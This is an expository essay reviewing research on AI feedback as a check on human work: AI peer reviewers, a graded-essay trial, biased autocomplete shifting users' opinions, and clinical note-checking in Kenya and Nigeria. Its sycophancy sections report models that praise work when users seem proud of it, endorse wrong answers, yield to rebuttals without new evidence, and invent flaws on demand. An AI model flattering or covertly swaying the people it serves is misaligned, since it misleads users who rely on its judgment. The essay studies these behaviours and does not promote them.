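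AI reviewers also emphasize different things than human reviewers do. In their own analysis of ICLR 2026 reviews, Abdulhai and colleagues found that AI reviews were 136 percent more likely than human ones to comment on reproducibility and 84 percent more likely to comment on scalability. Human reviews were 58 percent more likely to name clarity as a weakness. An author who followed only the AI reviews might make a paper easier to reproduce but leave it hard to read. This advice could help any one author, even though authors across the field would get less feedback on clarity.

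Baumann and colleagues argue that human reviewers' mistakes partly cancel out because they differ, while AI reviewers tend to make the same ones. A standard formula shows why this matters. If n reviewers have equally variable errors, each with variance σ², and the correlation between any two reviewers' errors is ρ, then

variance of the average error = σ² × [1/n + (1 − 1/n) × ρ]

If four reviewers' errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), the variance of their average score is a quarter of one reviewer's. If ρ is 0.5, the variance falls only to 62.5 percent, and adding more reviewers can't bring it below 50 percent. Baumann and colleagues found that AI reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. These correlations can't be used directly as ρ, because reviewers also agree when they are both right.

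One objection is that human disagreement is often just noise. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that in experiments at another conference, NeurIPS, different reviewers would have reached a different decision on about half of the accepted papers. They reply that errors cancel out, but that requires several human reviewers. A student who would otherwise get no feedback has no human reviews to average, and may gain more from an ordinary AI comment than the class loses in variety.

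Baumann and colleagues also tested what happens when authors write for the critic. They gave a model each of the 60 papers with an AI review of it, and had it rewrite the paper without any new research or human involvement. Across 24 combinations of models and prompts, AI reviewers' scores rose by an average of 0.45 on a 10-point scale. The average similarity between papers rose from 0.497 to 0.529. (The calculation covers 6,903 pairs, but 60 papers form only 1,770, so it is unclear exactly which texts it compares.)

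This test combines criticism with automatic rewriting, and the essay writers could not reject bad advice or phrase their own solutions. An AI that only criticizes probably puts less pressure on writers. Peer reviewers in the ICLR 2025 trial, for example, adopted fewer than one in five of the AI's suggestions. Writers may still feel pressure to comply if the AI's opinion affects their grade or whether their paper is accepted.

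### AI feedback that teachers checked first

The best evidence that AI criticism can improve essays comes from an introductory economics course at the University of Michigan in early 2025. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a system called FeedbackWriter with 354 students and 11 teaching assistants. The AI compared each essay with the instructors' detailed grading criteria and suggested comments, which the teaching assistant could use, edit or ignore. Students saw only the comments the teaching assistant sent, and they revised the essays themselves.

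The comments were often questions, which left the student to work out the answer. For example, if a student had described how a tax affected consumers but forgotten producers, the AI might suggest asking who bears the burden of the tax.

The researchers randomly chose which assistants would get AI suggestions for the first of two assignments, then swapped the groups for the second, so every assistant and student experienced both conditions. Essays improved between drafts by an average of 23 percentage points with AI suggestions and 17 points without them. After adjusting for the first draft and other differences, Lu and colleagues estimated a benefit of 5 points, or half a standard deviation, which is roughly equivalent to meeting two more of the grading criteria.

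The assistants did not save time, but they gave much more feedback, averaging 286 words per essay rather than 157. Some of the benefit may have come from the amount of feedback rather than from anything special about the AI's comments. The scoring could also favor the AI condition, because GPT-4o graded the drafts using the same procedure that had produced the suggestions, so students who fixed the flagged problems were likely to score well. A human expert agreed with 84.6 percent of GPT-4o's judgments in a sample of 60 essays, so the scores are reasonable, but they are not independent of the AI that produced the suggestions.

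The assistants overruled 11.3 percent of the AI's judgments about whether an essay met a criterion, and in interviews they said they formed their own view before checking the AI's. But the expert disagreed with about 15 percent of the AI's judgments, so the assistants may have missed some mistakes. The comparison is rough because the expert saw far fewer essays and could also be wrong.

Better revisions did not lead to better results on a test students took after submitting their final drafts. Average scores were 59 percent with AI suggestions and 56 percent without, but the difference disappeared after adjusting for the assignment and the quality of the final draft. More of the tests in the group without AI suggestions came from the second assignment, on which everyone scored much lower. Adjusting for draft quality, however, could hide learning that came from making a better revision. Lu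 and colleagues suggest that students had too little practice with each concept for the feedback to affect their scores.

The trial measured whether essays improved but not whether they became more alike. The assistants graded more consistently when they used the AI, which is usually desirable but could also mean that the AI's judgments anchored theirs. Shared criteria encourage some similarity among students' essays even without AI. For example, every good answer about a tax has to mention both buyers and sellers.

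### Whether writers' own opinions change

An AI system might also change what writers believe. The experiments on this use autocomplete, which suggests words as a person writes and so resembles criticism even less than rewriting does. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), participants wrote about whether social media is good for society, some with help from a model that favored one side. AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) reports that more than 1,500 people took part, and that those with an opinionated assistant were twice as likely to agree with it in their writing.

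Participants' answers to a later survey also shifted. Those who had written without an opinionated model were evenly divided, but 45 percent of those who had used a supportive model said social media was good for society. A critical model moved opinions the other way, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Most participants did not notice that their assistant was biased.

The newest replication, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, appeared in March 2026. A team led by Sterling Williams-Ceci and Mor Naaman ran two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. The topics included the death penalty, standardized testing and whether felons should vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Participants' attitudes again moved toward the model's position. Naaman told Scientific American that the team had warned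 people about the bias either before or after they wrote, and "nothing helped".

Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the suggestions also changed attitudes more than giving people ready-made arguments did. This fits the researchers' explanation that people partly persuaded themselves by writing the biased views. The team deliberately made the models one-sided and measured attitudes soon after the writing task, so the experiments do not establish how much an ordinary assistant changes opinions or how long the change lasts.

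Writing a draft first may offer some protection. *Reactive Writers* (2026), based on 19 interviews and an analysis of 1,291 writing sessions, found that people often started reading the AI's suggestions before they had finished working out their own ideas. They then developed ideas from the suggestions, yet felt fully in control because they could always edit the text. Authors in inverted oversight already have a draft, but an AI critic that keeps asking for arguments on one side could still lead them to write those arguments, and in these experiments writing in support of a view was enough to make people more sympathetic to it.

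## AI feedback that flatters the author

In the earlier cases, the worry is that people will defer too readily to an AI critic. The critic can also defer to the author, giving sycophantic feedback that shifts toward what the author appears to want to hear. A colleague's approval of a draft is useful evidence because the colleague could have objected. If an AI critic would praise any draft whose author seemed proud of it, its praise is no evidence of the draft's quality. The author may still mistake that praise for an independent check and stop looking for problems, which makes errors of omission more likely.

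### How researchers measure flattery

The standard test comes from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They asked five AI assistants to comment on math solutions, arguments and poems, then repeated each request with one added statement, such as that the user really liked the text or had not written it. GPT-4 judged which of the two responses was more positive. The assistants frequently gave the same text warmer feedback when the user said they liked it or had written it, and harsher feedback when the user said they disliked it.

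Those models are now old, but Naveed and Fain (2026) ran the same test on GPT-5.4-mini in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*. They tested it with no special instructions, with instructions to put accuracy before agreement, and with instructions to agree with users and validate them. The table shows how often the added statement made feedback more positive, excluding ties. If the statement had no effect, the figure would be about 50 percent.

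| Added statement | No special instructions | Accuracy first | Agree and validate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I really like" | 94.7% | 65.2% | 90.4% |
| "I wrote" | 79.5% | 64.4% | 80.8% |
| "I did not write" | 45.6% | 48.0% | 37.6% |
| "I really dislike" | 2.2% | 7.1% | 1.1% |

Without special instructions, the model was about as responsive to these cues as when Naveed and Fain told it to agree. But the test records only the direction of a change, so a friendlier opening sentence counts the same as a missed error, which harms the author far more.

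Work with known faults allows a stricter test of flattery. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) studied the notes that AI systems save about a user and load in later conversations. In the first conversation, a simulated user described a painful event, such as losing a pet, and asked for kindness. The user also mentioned a hobby, such as cooking, where criticism hurt them. In a new conversation, the model judged work that the user claimed to have written.

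With such a note, Claude Sonnet 4.6 endorsed 29.3 percent of 992 incorrect math solutions, up from 22.0 percent without one. Claude Opus 4.7 endorsed 21.8 percent, up from 15.6 percent. The effect was larger for poems. When the models had to choose between a better poem and a weaker one by the user, the five Claude models chose the user's poem 26 to 35 percentage points more often with the note. GPT-5.6 chose it 93 percent of the time with the note and 65 percent without. Flattery may therefore be worst where quality is partly a matter of taste and the author can't reliably check the verdict, although forcing the models to choose may exaggerate the difference between poems and math.

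The models missed many errors even without a note, but some of those misses were probably mistakes rather than flattery. The same caution applies to studies of feedback on students' work. *Evaluation of Large Language Models' educational feedback in Higher Education* (2026) reports that GPT-4o never corrected an error in its feedback, and *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) describes a model writing "Good work" about incorrect answers. Neither result includes a comparison in which only the student's apparent wishes changed, so these models may be lenient with everyone.

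### Why training can reward agreement

Developers commonly train AI assistants on human preferences. People compare two answers to the same request and choose the one they prefer. The developers train a second model, called a preference model, to predict these choices, and then adjust the assistant to produce answers that the preference model scores highly. If people tend to choose answers that agree with them, the process rewards agreement even though nobody intended it to.

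Sharma and colleagues looked for this tendency in 15,000 pairs of answers. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and how well the answer matched the user's beliefs. The researchers then estimated how much each feature contributed to people's choices:

probability of preferring answer A = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃

Each φ is 1 if answer A has more of the feature, −1 if answer B does, and 0 if they are equal. Each α is that feature's weight. If the answers are equal on every feature, s is 0 and the probability is 50 percent. The strongest features moved the probability by up to about 6 percentage points, a weight of roughly 0.24. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but people also favored truthful answers.

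People modestly prefer answers that agree with them, and some of that preference is justified. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of human preferences and found that the preferred answers were, on average, only somewhat more validating than the alternatives. The largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. Someone who chooses an answer that agrees with a correct claim is not rewarding flattery. In Sharma and colleagues' tests, optimizing answers for a preference model increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others.

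The clearest public example came in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively agreeable. According to *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), the company partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions. GitHub collects the same kind of reaction to evaluate its AI code reviewer. A company that trained an AI reviewer on such reactions would risk teaching it to withhold the comments authors least want to read.

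### When the author argues back

Authors often reply to criticism, and a good critic has to distinguish a reply that answers the objection from one that only insists the author is right. In *ReviewerToo*, Sahu, Larochelle and colleagues (2025) tested this with 1,963 papers submitted to ICLR 2025. AI reviewers built on the open model gpt-oss-120b recommended accepting or rejecting each paper, and the researchers compared these recommendations with the conference's decisions. In some versions of the test, another AI agent played the author and wrote a rebuttal, which the reviewers read before giving a final recommendation.

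The table gives results for three reviewers with different emphases. Sahu and colleagues label the source columns as error rates, but those labels contradict the accuracy they report. The table treats the figures as rates of correct decisions, which fits their other results and their written description.

| Reviewer's emphasis | Share of accepted papers it would accept, without and with a rebuttal | Share of rejected papers it would accept, without and with a rebuttal |
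|---|---|---|
| Theory | 76.0% → 88.0% | 31.6% → 55.5% |
| Clarity | 48.7% → 76.3% | 11.2% → 50.2% |
| Experiments | 45.4% → 73.5% | 12.9% → 51.5% |

After a rebuttal, each AI reviewer would have accepted at least half of the papers that the conference rejected. Rebuttals also led the reviewers to accept some good papers they would otherwise have turned down, but the reviewers hardly distinguished these from weaker ones. Of the papers they would have turned down without a rebuttal, they switched to accepting a net 50 to 54 percent of those the conference accepted and 35 to 44 percent of those it rejected.

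Sahu and colleagues say only that this "may hint" at sycophancy. The AI author could promise revisions, such as releasing code, and the reviewers may have believed those promises rather than tried to please the author. The study also had no people read the same rebuttals for comparison. Still, *When AI reviews science* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also found that AI referees yielded to confident rebuttals that contained no new evidence.

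Models also defer to users on questions with known answers. In the 2023 tests, one early Claude model wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 percent of questions when the user asked whether it was sure. In Naveed and Fain's tests, GPT-5.4-mini ended with 59.6 percent of its answers correct after a simulated user repeatedly argued for wrong ones. Instructions to put accuracy first raised this to 81.9 percent but barely changed its score on ordinary questions. The instructions apparently helped the model keep its correct answers without adding to its knowledge.

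*Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) reports that models often defer to a user who challenges them in a conversation, but do so less when they compare both answers as a judge. An author who disagrees with a criticism might therefore do better to put the criticism and the reply into a new conversation, without saying who wrote which. Some tools leave less room for argument. For example, the free AI reviewer by Jiang and Ng takes only a paper and an optional target venue, then returns a review.

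### What flattering answers do to people

The largest effects come from experiments on personal conflicts. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three of these experiments with 2,405 people in total. In two, participants imagined a conflict in which most people had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a response that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with an approving or disapproving AI. The table gives the estimated effect of approval, in points on roughly seven-point scales.

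| Outcome | Imagined conflict, first experiment (804 people) | Imagined conflict, second experiment (801 people) | Own conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Likelihood of asking it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

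In the second experiment, telling people that the response came from an AI rather than a person did not reduce its effect on their judgment. The effect was stronger among people who considered the adviser objective. This matters for authors, who often consult an AI critic because it has no personal reason to be kind.

These figures compare approval with disapproval, not with neutral advice or no advice. In the live chat described in their 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues told one version of the AI to treat the person's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. They had no neutral condition, partly because people often took neutral responses as approval. Some of the difference may come from disapproval making people doubt themselves.

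Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, did include a group without AI, and their results are more reassuring. They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then chatted with an ordinary AI model, which made 63 percent more arguments for a participant's leaning than against it. Yet the chats brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. Accuracy on tasks with correct answers also rose by 0.12 standard deviations. A more sycophantic version of the model weakened the convergence but did not leave people further apart than those who had no AI.

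Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some flattery and discount it, while still learning from the facts and counterarguments the AI provides. This may explain why their results look so different from those of Cheng and colleagues. An AI model can add useful facts about an investment, but its only information about a personal conflict is the user's account. An author's draft probably falls between these cases, because the AI can inspect the work but may have little information about the experiment or events behind it.

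People can discount flattery only if they notice it, and beginners may not. Bo and colleagues had 24 machine-learning novices use two chatbots to debug programs with planted errors. One chatbot supported the user's mistaken beliefs, and the other corrected them. Participants learned less and performed worse with the agreeable one. In exchanges involving a misconception, they relied on unhelpful advice 47.4 percent of the time with the agreeable chatbot and 3 percent with the other. Yet they rated the two as equally helpful, and 71 percent noticed no difference. The researchers deliberately made the contrast extreme by designing the agreeable chatbot to give inaccurate answers whenever the user was mistaken.

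Only Naveed and Fain tested feedback on people's own writing. They had 198 people draft two emails, one about a wrong delivery and one about noisy neighbors, and revise them after feedback from one of four versions of the AI. A language model scored the emails from 0 to 5. Scores rose by about 0.3 points on average, and final scores did not differ detectably between versions. People using the accuracy-first version added about 15 words per email, compared with 9 for people using the ordinary model.

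This is weak evidence that flattery is harmless to writing. The estimated difference between the accuracy-first and ordinary versions was 0.03 points, but the data are compatible with an advantage for accuracy of up to 0.18, more than half of the average improvement. The emails were also easy, and even the most agreeable version had instructions to comment on clarity, grammar and missing points. Feedback that praises an email can still give most of the help needed by mentioning the missing order number, but it is harder to praise a flawed proof and also give useful advice.

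Developers might hesitate to remove flattery because people seem to dislike models that agree with them less than current ones do. People don't seem to want much more agreement, either. In a separate experiment in which 200 people discussed policy questions, Naveed and Fain found that the accuracy-first version scored 0.78 points lower than the ordinary model for respect on a five-point scale, and 0.52 lower for trust. The more flattering versions did not score significantly higher than the ordinary model, and Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic model less useful and less enjoyable.

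### Asking for harsh criticism

An author who suspects flattery might ask the AI to be ruthless. Sahu and colleagues tested an AI reviewer whose instructions biased it toward rejection. It made the right decision on 53.6 percent of papers, compared with 70.6 percent for a neutral reviewer. Rejecting every paper would have been right slightly more often, about 54.5 percent of the time. A reviewer biased toward acceptance was right on 46.8 percent of papers, close to the roughly 45.5 percent it would have scored by accepting them all.

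That reviewer was a caricature, and most authors would ask the reviewer to find faults, not to reject the work. Liang and colleagues tested something closer to this. In a second set of conversations, the simulated user complained that earlier feedback had missed errors, for example before a failed exam, and that the AI had reassured them instead of correcting them. The models saved notes about these complaints, and about 92 percent of the notes contained an explicit rule for judging the user's work. The researchers then had the models review 40 arguments that two AI judges had confirmed were sound.

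Without a note, no Claude model claimed to find a flaw in more than 4 percent of these arguments. With a note, Opus 4.8 did so in 46 percent, Fable 5 in 54 percent, Opus 4.7 in 60 percent and Sonnet 5 in 65 percent. All five Claude models also gave lower grades to fully correct olympiad proofs. GPT-5.6 changed only slightly, so models do not inevitably find faults on demand.

Liang and colleagues do not report whether these notes also helped the models catch more real errors, which would be the benefit of asking for rigor. Even if they did, the wrong objections could do a lot of harm. Suppose an author submits 100 arguments, of which 20 are flawed. An ordinary critic catches 16 of the flawed ones and wrongly objects to 3 of the sound ones, so 16 of its 19 objections are correct. A harsh critic catches all 20 but wrongly objects to 48 of the 80 sound ones, or 60 percent, so only 20 of its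 68 objections are correct. An author who could check every objection might still prefer the harsh critic. But an author who followed every objection would fix 4 more flawed arguments with the harsh critic than with the ordinary one, and spoil 45 more sound ones.

The notes came from an earlier conversation, so a direct request in the same conversation might have a smaller or larger effect. The test with added statements gives some evidence. When a user said "I really dislike" the text, GPT-5.4-mini's feedback became more negative in almost 98 percent of comparisons, excluding ties. The text had not changed, so the extra negativity reflected the user's apparent opinion. Pretending to dislike a draft therefore biases the feedback against it instead of making the feedback neutral.

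AI critics already tend to list many objections. *GoodPoint* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 made an average of 20.72 points per paper, compared with 5.66 for human reviewers, and participants in its evaluation complained of invented criticism. Asking AI critics to find more faults would give authors still more to check.

Giving the critic fewer clues about the author's wishes looks more promising. In Naveed and Fain's test, saying that someone else had written the text left the ordinary model's feedback close to neutral, at 45.6 percent. Instructions to judge the work on its merits also reduced the effect of liking it, but hardly changed the effect of disliking it. An author using an AI system with memory may also have to turn memory off, because a note from an unrelated conversation can reveal the same wishes.

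## Clinicians whose notes were checked by AI in Kenya

A clinician usually has to decide what to do about an AI critic's comments while the patient waits, unlike an author, who can put them aside until the next day. The best-studied example is AI Consult, a tool that checks clinicians' notes at Penda Health, a private network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Clinical officers see most patients there. After a three-year diploma and an internship, they diagnose and prescribe on their own, often without a specialist to consult.

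In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), the clinical officer Vyonne Njeri describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold, but AI Consult flagged his high heart rate and recommended checking his heart. She heard a whoosh through her stethoscope, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. Njeri relied on the tool appropriately, because she tested its suggestion by examining the boy.

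### How AI Consult checks the notes

The first version, introduced in February 2024, gave advice only when a clinician clicked a button. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, report that clinicians used it in about 60 percent of visits and often did not follow correct advice.

The second version, from January 2025, runs without being asked. The electronic record has separate fields for the patient's complaint, the clinical notes, tests, diagnosis and medication. Whenever the clinician finishes typing in one of these and moves on, the software sends everything written so far to OpenAI's model GPT-4o, without the patient's identity. The model returns a color, a reason for it and a suggested action:

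- Green means no concerns and appears as a check mark.
- Yellow means a moderate concern and appears as a bell, which the clinician can open or ignore.
- Red means a possible danger to the patient and appears as a pop-up, which the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

After acknowledging a red alert, the clinician can still leave the decision as it was.

Penda had to experiment with the timing. It first considered running the check only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change. Checks that ran too early flagged problems in unfinished notes. In one test version, acknowledging a red alert counted as leaving a field, so a clinician who did this while still writing set off another check, which could produce another alert about the incomplete text. Engineers removed that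 trigger.

The other risk was alert fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to warnings because too many are unimportant. Noisy code reviewers have the same effect on programmers. Penda adjusted the alert thresholds by giving the model examples of what deserved each color. Missing vital signs, such as temperature, still triggered a red alert. Penda relaxed the threshold for gaps in the patient's history, which had been triggering too many red alerts and would have taken much fuller notes than the clinics normally kept to fix. According to OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), the tool also flagged missing blood pressure readings for children, which Penda does not routinely take.

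Even after these adjustments, 35 to 40 percent of visits by clinicians with access ended with an unresolved red alert in the first month. The rate was about the same among clinicians without access, whose notes the software checked without showing them the results. Penda then coached clinicians, appointed enthusiastic colleagues as advisers, and showed each clinician how their rate of unresolved alerts ranked against their peers'. The rate fell to 20 percent among clinicians with access and stayed at about 40 percent among the others. But rightly rejecting a red alert also worsened a clinician's ranking, because the alert still counted as unresolved.

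### The 2025 rollout study

Penda had randomly given half the clinicians at each clinic access to AI Consult. Korom and colleagues compared 57 clinicians who had access with 49 who did not, at 15 clinics between January 30 and April 18, 2025. OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, funded the study and took part in the analysis. The paper gives a total of 39,849 visits, but its two groups add up to 39,579, so someone may have transposed two digits.

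A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used AI. The table shows the results after the first month, when the coaching had begun.

| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 32% | 11 |
| Tests | 10% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 14 |

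These figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35 to 29 percent of visits, and treatment errors from about 57 to 49 percent. The physicians often disagreed about what counted as an error. Their agreement scored between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Visits also took longer with AI Consult, at a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it.

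When Penda called patients eight days after their visits, 3.8 percent of those in the AI group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 60 percent of patients had no follow-up data.

Physicians found a treatment error in 34 percent of the visits where the tool's last rating of the treatment was green, compared with 68 percent where it was red. A clinician who stopped checking the treatment after a green rating would therefore have missed many errors. The study did not measure whether green ratings made clinicians less careful.

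### Learning, or better paperwork

The most interesting result for later oversight is that the share of AI-group visits with an initial red alert, before any correction, fell from 45 to 35 percent over the study. The comparison group's rate stayed between 45 and 50 percent. Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians were learning to avoid common mistakes before the tool flagged them. If so, the tool was building their skill rather than eroding it. The comparison group rules out some other explanations, such as a change in the tool's thresholds or in seasonal illnesses, which would have affected both groups.

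Clinicians may have learned to write notes that avoid alerts. AI Consult checks only what the clinician writes down, so someone who always examined a child's ears but never recorded it could prevent an alert by adding a sentence, without changing the child's care. Penda also coached clinicians to write their notes during the visit rather than afterwards, so the notes may have been more complete at the first check.

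In the AI group, the median clinical note grew from about 500 to 600 characters. It grew almost as much in the comparison group, from 400 to 490, but red alerts didn't fall there. So if better paperwork explains the difference in red alerts, clinicians with AI Consult must have learned which details to include, not just to write more.

The best evidence that clinicians learned is that initial red alerts about treatment also fell, by 10 to 15 percentage points. A prescription is a decision, so a more detailed note is less likely to prevent an alert about it. But some treatment alerts were about paperwork. One clinician complained that giving a single immediate dose set off a red alert for incomplete management.

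Another warning sign is that the measured reduction in treatment errors was 22 percent when GPT-4.1 graded the notes, compared with 13 percent when physicians did. The clinicians had already spent weeks responding to a different language model. Korom and colleagues suggest that the gap may be due to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people work to satisfy it.

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly, in Nigeria, whether better notes mean better care. At two clinics, 21 community health workers examined patients and wrote a care plan for each, then revised it after feedback from a language model. A physician at the clinic examined each patient separately, provided the actual treatment, and later rated both versions of the plan without being told which was which. The reviewers in the Penda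 study, by contrast, read only the notes, so they could not take account of anything the clinician had missed or left out.

The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54 percent of 660 patients, and said after 95 percent of visits that the AI had helped them provide better care. But the physicians found an error in 64 percent of the original plans they rated, and the revisions lowered this by only about 1 percentage point, which could be due to chance. Revised plans omitted slightly fewer medicines and care instructions but included more tests of little use. Laboratory results showed that the feedback led health workers to order fewer unnecessary malaria tests but more unnecessary tests for urinary infections and anemia. They did not detect significantly more cases of any of the three conditions.

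Academic doctors read the notes for 59 of the patients, whom the researchers had picked for unusually harmful plans or large changes in ratings. By the academic doctors' ratings, the share of plans with an error fell by 16 percentage points. By the ratings of the physicians who had seen the same patients, it fell by 4 points, which was not statistically significant. The academic doctors may have been right, since the disagreement was mostly about patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, whose long-term risks a specialist may judge better.

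The Nigerian results show that higher ratings from people who read the notes are weak evidence of better care. But the Nigerian workers had a different tool and narrower training than Penda's clinical officers, so their results do not show that Penda's clinicians improved only their notes.

To test for learning, Penda could have taken AI Consult away from clinicians who had used it and checked whether their notes still set off fewer alerts. A colonoscopy study has examined doctors' unaided work in this way. Penda had a chance to do the same when a new trial began in its clinics four days after the rollout study ended, because the trial probably assigned some former users to work without the tool. The trial's results do not include this comparison.

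### A trial that measured patients' outcomes

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the new trial, which randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025, and the main analysis included 9,347 of them. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, or suffering from a mistake such as a missed diagnosis.

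Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2 percent) and 94 of 4,654 in the other (2.0 percent). The usual way to compare such results is an odds ratio. The odds are the number of failures divided by the number of other patients, and a ratio below 1 favors AI:

raw odds ratio = (102 / 4,591) / (94 / 4,560) ≈ 1.08

The raw figures slightly favored working without AI, but after adjusting for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the researchers estimated an odds ratio of 0.77 in favor of AI, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.08.

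This can happen when the two groups have different shares of their patients at clinics where failure is common. Suppose AI reduces failures by a fifth at each of two clinics, but most AI patients attend the clinic with more failures:

| Invented example | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 120 of 3,000 (4.0%) | 50 of 1,000 (5.0%) |
| Clinic B | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
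| Both clinics | 128 of 4,000 (3.2%) | 80 of 4,000 (2.0%) |

In this example, AI does better at each clinic but worse in total. The real trial also had an uneven mix, because the researchers randomly assigned clinicians rather than patients. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23 percent of the AI group's patients but 9 percent of the other group's, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2 percent and 13 percent. Agweyu and colleagues do not give the failure rate at each clinic, so the mix of clinics is a likely but unconfirmed explanation. Adjusting for individual clinicians may also have mattered, since it keeps a few clinicians with many patients and many failures from dominating the result.

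Neither figure establishes a benefit or a harm. The confidence interval runs from 45 percent lower odds of failure to 8 percent higher. The researchers planned the trial to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2 percent to 1 percent, which was optimistic for a tool that only gives advice. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. Michigan Public's report also describes a 23 percent decrease in treatment failures, but that figure comes from the adjusted odds ratio, and the AI group had eight more failures.

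The notes improved much more clearly. A panel of six Kenyan family physicians assessed 2,000 visits, and clinicians with AI Consult had about 70 percent higher odds of a better rating for diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness of notes. As in Nigeria, it is unclear how much care improved along with the notes. The software let clinicians copy the AI's suggestions into the record, so the physicians may have been partly rating the AI's own text. The trial also found no clear difference in specific decisions, such as whether clinicians used antibiotics correctly for patients with a fever or started treatment for newly diagnosed high blood pressure.

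Some decisions may have changed, though. Spending on antibiotics was about 15 US cents lower per patient in the AI group, while running the model cost 4 cents. The antibiotic comparison was one of several that the researchers added after the trial, so it needs confirmation.

### What clinicians did with 1,000 red alerts

The trial also gives unusually detailed evidence on deference, because the physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and the clinicians' responses to them. The physicians judged 91.8 percent of the alerts definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. But clinicians fully followed only 19.5 percent of the alerts, partly followed 57.3 percent and did not follow 23.2 percent at all.

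| Experts' rating of the alert | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely safe and appropriate | 130 | 234 | 130 | 494 |
| Mostly safe and appropriate | 50 | 298 | 76 | 424 |
| Neutral | 6 | 25 | 9 | 40 |
| Unsafe or inappropriate | 9 | 16 | 17 | 42 |
| All alerts | 195 | 573 | 232 | 1,000 |
| Clinician's decision judged justified | 180 | 86 | 18 | 284 |

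The experts considered 284 of the 1,000 decisions justified. In 701 of the other 716, the clinician had followed the alert only partly or not at all. By the experts' standard, the main problem was too little reliance on the AI rather than too much.

Clinicians distinguished to some extent between good and bad advice. They rejected 40 percent of the unsafe or inappropriate alerts and 22 percent of the safe ones, a difference larger than chance would usually produce. But they fully followed nine of the 42 bad alerts, or 21 percent, about the same rate as for safe ones. Independent reviewers did not link any of the trial's 33 hospitalizations and deaths to the AI.

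The experts' standard may have been too strict. Clinicians partly followed 298 alerts that were only "mostly" safe and appropriate, which seems reasonable. But the experts approved of 86 partial responses in total, so they must have judged at least 212 of these 298 unjustified. Some clinicians may have ignored the most important part of the advice, and some patients may have refused a test or already left. In the Nigerian study, doctors who had examined the patients valued the AI's advice less than doctors who only read the notes, which is another reason for caution.

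An earlier study of the button-operated version seems to show the opposite pattern, with clinicians following harmful advice more often than beneficial advice. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, had physicians review 1,469 visits from 2024, and the physicians found harmful recommendations in 115 of them. Clinicians appeared to adopt the harmful advice fully in 25 of those visits and partly in 42, or 58 percent altogether. The researchers counted clinicians as acting on beneficial advice when the final notes reduced a risk present in the original ones, which happened in only 22 percent of cases.

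The two percentages are not really comparable. When the researchers re-examined the most serious cases, they found that the AI had mostly failed to correct a mistake, for example by endorsing a wrong treatment already in the notes. A clinician who then changed nothing would count as having adopted harmful advice, while following beneficial advice required a change. Clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62 percent of all visits, so much of the apparent preference for bad advice could be inertia. The AI's approval would still be harmful if it made a clinician surer of a mistaken plan, but the study could not detect that.

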